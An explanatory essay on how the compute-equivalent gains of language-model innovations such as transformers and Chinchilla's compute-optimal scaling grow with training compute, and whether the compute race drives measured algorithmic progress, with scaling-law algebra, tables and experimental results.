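# Scale dependence of algorithmic innovations and its link to the compute race

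## What compute-equivalent gains measure and what the claim says

Companies that train language models have improved them by using more computation and by using it more efficiently. Researchers call the gains in efficiency algorithmic progress. A common estimate is that they are about threefold a year, meaning that a model of a given quality takes roughly a third of the computation it took a year earlier. Some innovations save little computation in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. If most of the progress comes from innovations like that, then a company that buys more computing power also gets more algorithmic progress, and part of the gain in efficiency is a result of the growth in computing power. If companies also buy computing power to keep up with each other, their rivalry contributes to both trends.

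### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, in the run that produces a model. For an ordinary model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, estimates training compute at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4 of 2023.

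Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. It falls in a regular way as training grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part of text that no model could predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. When a developer divides compute between $N$ and $D$ in the best proportion, the loss above $E$, called the reducible loss, falls as a power of training compute. That power is the scaling exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of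 0.093 for small models of a modern design. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the reducible loss.

An AI company uses its chips to train the models it releases, to run experiments, and to serve users, which is called inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took roughly a tenth of it. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Experiment compute is the part used to test ideas. Denain and Wu count the final runs as R&D compute, but other writers use that phrase for the experiments alone. Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of the arithmetic, because chips sit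 idle more often between short trials than during one long run.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method needs 3 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 1. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is then 3.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a general procedure for measuring compute-equivalent gain. It compares the performance of two models trained with the same compute $C$, one with the innovation and one without. It then estimates the compute $C'$ at which the old method would have matched the better performance of the model with the innovation. The gain is $C'/C$.

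This gives one number at one budget. Gundlach and colleagues generalize it to a function $f$, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old method with compute $C$. They fix the budget of the old method, whereas Davidson and colleagues fix the budget of the new one. The choice makes no difference if the gain is the same at every scale, but if the gain grows with scale, "a tenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP" means different things under the two conventions.

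An innovation is scale-independent if its gain stays about the same at every amount of training compute, and scale-dependent if the gain changes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the hypothetical example in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* of a method worth a factor of 2 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at $10^{25}$. One test would be enough to find a scale-independent method's gain, but for a scale-dependent method researchers have to test at many scales or extrapolate. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps bigger models more, but they calculated each technique's gain only at the scale used in the paper that introduced it.

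Four innovations come up repeatedly in this debate:

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before; it was the standard design for language models until about 2017.
- A transformer, the design that replaced it, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in a passage and processes the whole passage in parallel during training.
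- Compute-optimal scaling is a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data, and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 moved the balance towards data compared with the "Kaplan" rule of 2020.
- A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can grow without a matching rise in the arithmetic per token.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over an older method, called the reference algorithm. A run of 10 units with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 30, because the old method would have needed 30 units to do as well. An essay on software progress by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates these gains with a graph of capability against training compute. A scale-independent innovation shifts the whole line left by the same distance, while a scale-dependent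 one tilts the line, so the horizontal gap between old and new widens as compute grows.

Measured algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated it from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is the source of the threefold yearly figure. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever remains after they have accounted for compute. That remainder includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, and Ho and colleagues say that their model cannot separate the two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists how to measure algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties in *A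 simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

The measure also works poorly for some innovations. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that much model research mainly contributed by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it prevented the numerical failures and memory shortages that stop big runs. A stabilising technique may save no compute in a small run that would have finished anyway. The ratio is also undefined if the old method levels off and cannot match the new method's performance at any compute budget.

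### The claim as a chain

The claim that a compute race drives measured algorithmic progress requires three conditions: large innovations must gain value with scale (the payoff effect), experiment compute must limit research (the discovery effect), and competition must raise spending on compute. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

**The payoff effect** concerns innovations already in use. Suppose a method has a gain of 10 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 30 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Developers adopt it at the smaller budget, then three years later train at the larger one without changing anything else. Their gain over the old method has tripled without any new invention. A university group whose budget stayed at $10^{20}$ FLOP would have seen no improvement over those three years. If an analyst uses the new method as the reference algorithm, measured progress is zero for everyone.

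Gundlach and colleagues argue that the moves from LSTMs to transformers and to compute-optimal scaling both produce gains that grow with scale, and that together they account for most of the historical gains they can reconstruct. The link to the compute race would not hold if gains from the large innovations were flat at the scales companies now use. Some gains may even shrink with scale. Forethought points to work in which filtering the training data helps at small compute budgets but hurts at large ones.

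Algebra can show how a gain must grow if two scaling laws hold, but testing whether they hold takes experiments. Controlled experiments are the most direct evidence, since a researcher can train both methods at several budgets and measure the gap at each. They are expensive, however, so published comparisons use tiny models, and any figure for a frontier model comes from extending fitted lines far beyond the data. Historical records cover larger scales, but new algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together, and Ho and colleagues warn that this makes their contributions hard to separate.

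**The discovery effect** concerns innovations that nobody has yet found or confirmed. More experiment compute allows more and larger trials. Forethought stresses the size of the trials. A new method has to beat a baseline that engineers have tuned for years, and if its advantage grows with scale, it will stand out only in a big enough test. For example, even a crude transformer built at today's scale would clearly beat an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. A researcher who could run only small trials would discard such a method.

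The payoff effect depends on the compute a company puts into a single training run, while the discovery effect depends on the compute it uses for experiments. A firm that rents a huge cluster for one run with published methods gets the payoff effect but discovers little. If it uses the same chip-hours for thousands of small trials, it may discover a good deal, but it won't see the payoff until it trains something large. Discovery takes compute even without scale dependence, since researchers must still run trials to learn that a method with a constant twofold gain works. The link between compute and discovery would break if skilled researchers turned out to be the scarce input, or if small trials predicted the results of large runs well enough.

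Economists can estimate how easily researchers and compute substitute for one another, which bears directly on this link. Laboratories' accounts of what slows their work are also relevant. They come from people with first-hand knowledge, but a company raising money for data centres has a reason to describe compute as its bottleneck.

**Competition** connects both effects to a race. The growth in spending is easy to document. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about 50 billion dollars of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The motive is much harder to establish. The same page attributes Anthropic's search for more compute to fast-growing demand for its models, and a company with paying customers waiting would buy chips even if it had no rivals. Compute used to serve those customers produces neither effect, at least not directly.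 Spending records can show how much compute firms bought and sometimes what they used it for, but the claim also requires an estimate of how much less they would have bought if their rivals had not advanced.

The payoff effect and the discovery effect operate in parallel, so "chain" is a slightly misleading word for this structure. Either effect is enough to make measured progress depend on compute. If one did not hold, the dependence would be weaker and would work through a different budget. If the competition link did not hold, measured progress would still depend on compute, but not because of the race.

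### Forecasts that multiply two trends

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so forecasters can extrapolate each factor separately and multiply the results. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put the growth of each at about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of roughly 3), which together raise effective compute about tenfold each year.

While both trends continue, multiplying them gives the right answer whether or not one drives the other, but it can fail when compute growth changes. If compute growth slows to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year for four years, a forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent will keep it at half an order of magnitude a year and predict that effective compute rises by three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute, the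 rise is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. A forecaster who keeps multiplying the old algorithmic trend by the new compute trend is assuming that the payoff and discovery effects are both negligible.

Not every forecaster makes that assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat training compute, experiment compute and the algorithmic multiplier as separate quantities, and assume that experiment compute alone drives the multiplier. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI agents can complete. They call the assumption about experiment compute contestable, and it is a strong one because it leaves researchers' labour out of the main equation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), experiment compute limits the pace of research, but labour and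 the quality of researchers' judgement also matter.

Both models allow for the discovery effect, but the payoff effect requires the multiplier to rise with the size of the training run, even when research has produced nothing new. Epoch AI's essay reviews models of how fast AI research might accelerate once AI systems carry it out, and its author knows of none that explicitly counts growth in training compute as a source of algorithmic progress.

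## The mathematics of gains that grow with compute, and the case of compute-optimal scaling

Given scaling laws for the old and new methods, a few lines of algebra show how fast the payoff effect raises a gain as compute grows.

### The gain from two scaling laws

Suppose the two methods share the same irreducible loss $E$. With training compute $C$, the old method's reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's is $bC^{-\beta}$. A developer spends $C$ on the new method. The old method would need some other amount, $C'$, to do equally well, and because $E$ is the same on both sides it drops out:

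$$aC'^{-\alpha} = bC^{-\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C' = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha}$$

Dividing by $C$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

If the exponents match, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the new method is worse than the old one below a break-even budget. If $\beta$ is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute grows.

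As a hypothetical example, let $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.10$. The gain then grows as $C^{0.25}$, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by 1.78. If the two methods break even at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the new one has a gain of about 3 at $10^{20}$, 10 at $10^{22}$ and 32 at $10^{24}$. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, which would multiply the gain by 1.41 each year even if researchers invented nothing new. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would grow by a factor of 1.19, and if compute stopped growing, the gain would stay constant.

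In logarithmic terms, 1.41-fold is a little under a third of the threefold yearly progress that forecasters usually assume. With compute growing fourfold a year, a single pair of methods could produce the whole threefold rate only if $\beta$ were about 1.8 times $\alpha$.

These figures express the gain as a function of the new method's budget. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's budget instead, which makes the power of $C$ equal to $1 - \alpha/\beta$, or 0.2 in the example. A tenfold rise in compute then multiplies the gain by 1.58, and a year's growth multiplies it by 1.32. Under both conventions, the new method with $10^{22}$ FLOP matches the old one with $10^{23}$, but the first assigns that tenfold gain to a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP and the second to a budget of $10^{23}$.

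The yearly rise also depends on measuring progress at a growing compute budget. At a fixed target loss, each method needs a fixed amount of compute, so progress is a single jump when developers adopt the new method. Growing budgets look like continuing progress when an analyst calculates each year how much compute the old method would have needed to match that year's largest models. They can also look like progress when an analyst fits one yearly rate to models of many sizes.

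One of the formula's two easily broken conditions is that the old and new methods have the same irreducible loss. If the new method had a lower one, the gain would become undefined beyond some finite budget. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this loss separately for LSTMs and for older and newer transformers and got about 1.9 each time, so the assumption seems reasonable for those models.

The other condition is that both exponents are measured using the same text, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and method of counting compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare an exponent of 0.093 for their own transformers with 0.154 for DeepMind's, which used different text and a different tokenizer. Using 0.093 as the old exponent and 0.154 as the new one would give a gain that grows 4.5-fold with every tenfold rise in compute, even though both teams were training much the same kind of model.

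### Rapid progress against one reference, none against another

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with exponentially growing budgets. The models' gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. Their gain over ordinary dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, stays at a factor of 2, so its yearly growth is 0 percent.

Both rates are correct. A mixture-of-experts model with compute $C$ matches a dense transformer with $2C$, and that dense transformer matches an LSTM with far more. Only the gain from LSTM to transformer grows with scale, so all of the 63 percent comes from the gap between those two methods, both of which were in use by 2017. The exact rate is less certain than the contrast between the two rates. With their fitted exponents (0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers) and compute growing 4.1-fold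 a year, the formula gives 48 percent a year under their convention and 73 percent under the other.

The right reference depends on the question. A historian explaining why the models of 2023 were so much better than those of 2012 has good reason to compare them with LSTMs, which developers would otherwise have used. A forecaster estimating what next year's research will add should use the current method as the reference. Adding a rate measured against LSTMs to a capability trend that already includes the benefits of larger transformers would count the same improvement twice.

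### Two rules for dividing compute

Compute-optimal scaling is the clearest historical example of a scale-dependent gain that researchers can calculate instead of measuring, because it kept the model's design and changed only the split between parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$.

The first influential rule came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers). They found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the data as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use about twice the data.

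A separate law in the same paper, about how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, implied that data should grow as $C^{0.54}$, twice the exponent in the compute-optimal law. Kaplan and colleagues noticed the contradiction and concluded that their laws must break down at or before roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

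Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. First they took the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute. Then they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. Finally they fitted to all the results the loss formula that Ho and colleagues later borrowed, here with $p$ and $q$ as its exponents because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ already stand for scaling exponents:

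$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}}$$

The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $p = 0.34$ and $q = 0.28$. Since compute is about $6ND$, a larger model means less data at the same budget. The loss is lowest where one percent more parameters would help exactly as much as one percent more data, which happens when $pA/N^p = qB/D^q$. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,p/(p+q)}$$

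The three approaches give exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly three when compute grows tenfold. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks, it scored 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for Gopher.

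The comparison is strong evidence that the new split was better at about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. But Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mixture of text, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also covers only one budget, so it can't show that the advantage grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules directly at $10^{21}$ FLOP as well, where theirs was again clearly better, but they ran no tests between those scales. The claim that the advantage grows therefore depends on the fitted formula.

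### Why Kaplan's fit went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed an explanation that turned out to be mostly wrong. They suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, but Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and then removed its flaws one at a time, using over 900 training runs. Their reproduction put the exponent for model size at 0.84 to 0.86. (Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for an inefficient batch size, the amount of text in each training step.) Three corrections brought it down:

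- **The last layer.** Kaplan's team left out the arithmetic of the final layer, which produces the predictions. The omission hid about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- **Warm-up.** A run begins with a period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team made this period the same length for all models, and it was so long that small models reached their ideal amount of training before it ended. They needed extra data just to get past it, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with compute. A shorter warm-up for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.
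- **Tuning.** Choosing the batch size, the learning rate and one optimizer setting separately for each model size lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.52.

Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final result of about 0.5 did not require learning-rate decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by algebra. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was true, generated artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left embedding parameters out of the count. A fit to those curves gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model and almost none of a large one, so leaving them out bends the curve at the small end. A straight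 line fitted to the bent part therefore has the wrong slope for larger models.

This history also bears on the discovery effect. DeepMind found the error with larger experiments, and Porian and colleagues note that all three flaws fade as models grow, so more compute would have exposed them even if nobody had diagnosed them. But careful small experiments were also enough to find the error. Porian and colleagues used less than a thousandth of Gopher's compute for their final fit, including tuning, and Pearce and Song recovered an exponent of 0.49 from five models with under 5 million parameters each. Both teams had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for.

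The gains from these corrections shrank as compute grew. At the smallest budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5, a large amount given that the biggest run in the study reached a loss of 2.94. Both made little difference at larger budgets, while lowering the learning rate during the run helped more as the budget increased.

### How the gain grows without a better exponent

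Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's does not change the transformer architecture, the kind of training text, or $p$ and $q$ in the loss formula. The gain grows because the split that Kaplan's rule recommends gets further from the best one as compute rises.

Suppose a model has $k$ times the ideal number of parameters for its budget, and therefore $1/k$ of the ideal data. Inserting this into the loss formula, and asking how much compute an optimal run would need to match the result, gives

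$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{q\,k^{-p} + p\,k^{q}}{p+q}\right)^{(p+q)/pq}$$

The formula does not include compute, so a given degree of imbalance wastes the same fraction of the budget at every scale. Small errors waste little compute. With the corrected constants described below, correcting a model that is twice the ideal size gives a gain of 1.2. The gain is 1.9 at four times the ideal size and 4.2 at eight times.

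Under Kaplan's rule, $k$ grows with compute. Model size rises as $C^{0.73}$ when it should rise as about $C^{0.5}$, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of actual to optimal model size by 1.7. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules agree at one budget, about $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP with Hoffmann's original constants, where the gain is 1. Below that budget, Kaplan's rule makes models too small, so as compute rises, the gain falls to 1 and then increases.

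Under Kaplan's rule, the shortage of data accounts for nearly all of the reducible loss at very large budgets. Data grows only as $C^{0.27}$, so the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.27q}$, or about $C^{-0.076}$, compared with $C^{-0.154}$ for the optimal split. The earlier formula for two scaling laws then applies, and under Gundlach and colleagues' convention the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. The innovation therefore leaves the exponents in the underlying loss formula unchanged, but it does change the exponent a developer would get by following each rule indefinitely.

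### How much compute the change saved

Ho and colleagues used the loss functions from the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers to find the lowest loss each predicts at a given compute budget. They then calculated how much compute it takes under the Chinchilla law to reach the loss that the Kaplan law predicts. The gain was a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They equate the change with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress.

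Gundlach and colleagues instead put Kaplan's split into Hoffmann's loss formula. They got a 3.7-fold gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the budget they use for a notable 2023 model. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 16 percent of the progress they reconstruct since 2012.

The similar figures of 4 and 3.7 apply to compute budgets almost 200 times apart. At PaLM's budget of about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' equation gives a gain of 26. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ho and colleagues used Kaplan's formula to predict the performance of a model built to Kaplan's rule, while Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's, in which the shortage of data reduces performance much more.

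The size of the gain also depends on the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and refitted the formula. The corrected values of $p$ and $q$ are 0.348 and 0.366, which bring the third approach into line with the other two. They also lower the gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP from 3.7 to 2.3.

The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. On one large set of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but it was barely better at the points furthest from the data it was fitted to. A gain of 26 at PaLM's scale depends on the same kind of distant extrapolation, for a split between parameters and data that nobody tried at that size.

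A more serious weakness is that developers may never have followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models the recipe is unknown. Porian and colleagues say that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Ho and colleagues argue that developers came close to following it, because GPT-3 and PaLM used only 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter. Those ratios are far below Chinchilla's 20, but also far above what Kaplan's rule prescribes.

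The table below makes the comparison for four large models that were developed before the Chinchilla rule or without its influence. MT-NLG is a Microsoft and Nvidia model. The last two columns give the results of Hoffmann's formula, with its original constants, first for the model as its developers trained it and then for a model that uses the same compute but follows Kaplan's rule.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain from an optimal split, as trained | Gain if the model had followed Kaplan's rule |
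|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 3.9 | 13 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 6.3 | 17 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 3.6 | 26 |

All four models had several times more data per parameter than the rule called for. Kaplan and colleagues also described a version of the rule for training in larger batches, which uses more data, but even that version calls for only about half a token per parameter for GPT-3. They wrote in 2020 that hardware limits usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is efficient.

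Under Kaplan's rule, the gain rises steadily with compute budget across the four models, but the gain for the models as trained does not. For example, PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and wasted a similar share of it. With the corrected constants, the gains as trained fall to 1.6, 2.0, 2.9 and 1.7, in order of increasing budget, again with no steady rise. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that switching to Chinchilla's rule cut the compute developers needed by a factor of about two to four, with little sign that the saving grew with budget.

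However, most of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. If developers had kept to that habit, the waste would have grown faster than under Kaplan's rule, because data would not have increased at all. By Hoffmann's formula, an optimal run with $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would match even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected constants raise that figure to $1.5 \times 10^{24}$, which is still less than PaLM used and less than the estimates for GPT-4. At today's budgets, the gain over the old practice is therefore undefined, because no amount of compute spent on 300 billion tokens would match an optimal run.

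Developers probably would not have gone on that way. PaLM's team had already moved to 780 billion tokens, probably before the new rule was known. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the episode as the late correction of one mistake in settings that developers otherwise kept close to optimal. On that reading, the growing gap between the two rules measures how harmful the mistake would have become, and a company that raised its budget after 2022 got no new algorithmic progress from the correction.

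*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers now train small models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run. With the corrected constants, a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter needs about 1.6 times the training compute of an optimal one to reach the same loss. GPT-3, which was trained on too little data for its size, was inefficient by almost exactly the same factor. An analyst who counts only training compute would record the use of extra data as a loss of efficiency, even when it lowers the total cost of training the model and serving its users.

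## Experiments comparing LSTMs and transformers

Researchers have to train both LSTMs and transformers at many sizes to find out whether transformers have a larger scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues did this in 2025 and revised their figures in November 2026. They attribute most of the algorithmic progress they can reconstruct to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so much of the case for the payoff effect depends on the result of this comparison.

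### Three kinds of model on the same text

All the models learned from the same collection of web text, so differences in data can't explain a difference in exponents.

The modern transformer has the components most developers now use. The retro transformer is the same model with older versions of four components: the activation function (which each unit applies to its input), the encoding of word order, the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, and the schedule that lowers the learning rate. The LSTM has a single layer and mostly uses settings that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom published in 2017.

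The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million, so even the largest model was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes of each kind of model, then used the trend to set it at the other sizes. All three kinds got the same amount of tuning. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio, so that no model stopped before it reached its most efficient point. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. LSTM developers used to rely on dropout, but it made results worse when there was plenty of fresh text. Removing it cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

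They then subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the lowest loss each kind of model reached at each amount of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 19 percent of the modern transformer's reducible loss but only about 14 percent of the LSTM's.

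### How fast the gain grows

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Models at either loss are poor by current standards. Adding back the irreducible loss of 1.9 gives total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, which correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 and 80 equally likely tokens, respectively.

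Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate the gain at the compute budgets developers used. To count the gain from Chinchilla's rule separately, they compared the LSTM with a "Kaplan" transformer, which is the retro model with its performance adjusted for Kaplan's division of compute. The estimated gain from switching from LSTMs to these transformers is 77-fold at the compute of notable models in 2017 and 352-fold at the compute of those in 2023. Both designs existed in 2017, so the increase comes entirely from larger budgets.

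The revision changed these numbers, and commentary from before November 2026 uses the old ones.

| Gain over the LSTM | First version (2025) | Revision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer, reducible loss of 3.4 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Modern transformer, reducible loss of 2.5 | 26 | 29 |
| Extrapolated to 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Extrapolated to 2023 compute, Kaplan transformer | 725 | 352 |

The small-scale gains rose slightly while the extrapolated gain for 2023 fell by half, which gives some idea of how much the extrapolation magnifies changes in the fitted lines. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the older total of 6,930 for all innovations combined.

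Two outside estimates are lower than the extrapolated 2017 figure, but of the same order. Ho and colleagues put the gain from LSTMs to transformers at 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), put it at 20- to 50-fold at around $10^{19}$ FLOP. These estimates are a useful check only near 2017 budgets, and don't test a several-hundred-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

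### What the smaller components add

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a model and measures how much worse the model gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using the reducible loss of 3.4 as the target, and found these gains:

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
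| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these reaches a factor of 2, and their combined gain seems to be smaller than the separate figures suggest. Multiplying the gains for the four components that distinguish the retro transformer from the modern one gives 3.55, but the combined gain from the fitted lines is only 1.33. For the whole move from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the corresponding figures are 21.7 and 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each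 part contributed.

The size of this effect depends on how the gains are measured. A footnote calculates them from the training curves instead of the fitted lines, and gets 2.7 from retro to modern and 5.9 from LSTM to modern. Dividing the second by the first gives 2.2 for the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Multiplying that by 3.55 predicts a total of 7.8, compared with the measured 5.9. The components still combine to less than their product, but most of the discrepancy is gone.

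Whether the small gains grow with compute matters more for the payoff effect. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that experiments this small could easily miss the benefits of other innovations. The retro transformer partly answers this objection, since its exponent is close to the modern transformer's. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the gain would increase by a factor of only 1.6 over five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also compared AdamW with SGD at several scales and found a roughly constant gap.

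But they did not run a scaling test for each component, so a shrinking gain from one component could mask a growing gain from another. They also expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on passage length, and their passages were only 128 tokens long. Another commenter listed many newer techniques that the ablations left out, including the Muon optimizer. A co-author replied that those techniques fall outside the period the paper covers, 2012 to the first half of 2023.

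### Does architecture change the exponent?

Droppo and Elibol (2021) had made a similar comparison at Amazon in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. Their models learned to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of English voice commands. The LSTMs and transformers had the same input and output stages and differed only in the part that summarises what came before. The scaling exponent was 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, and the irreducible loss was the same for both. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but transformers improved faster as they grew.

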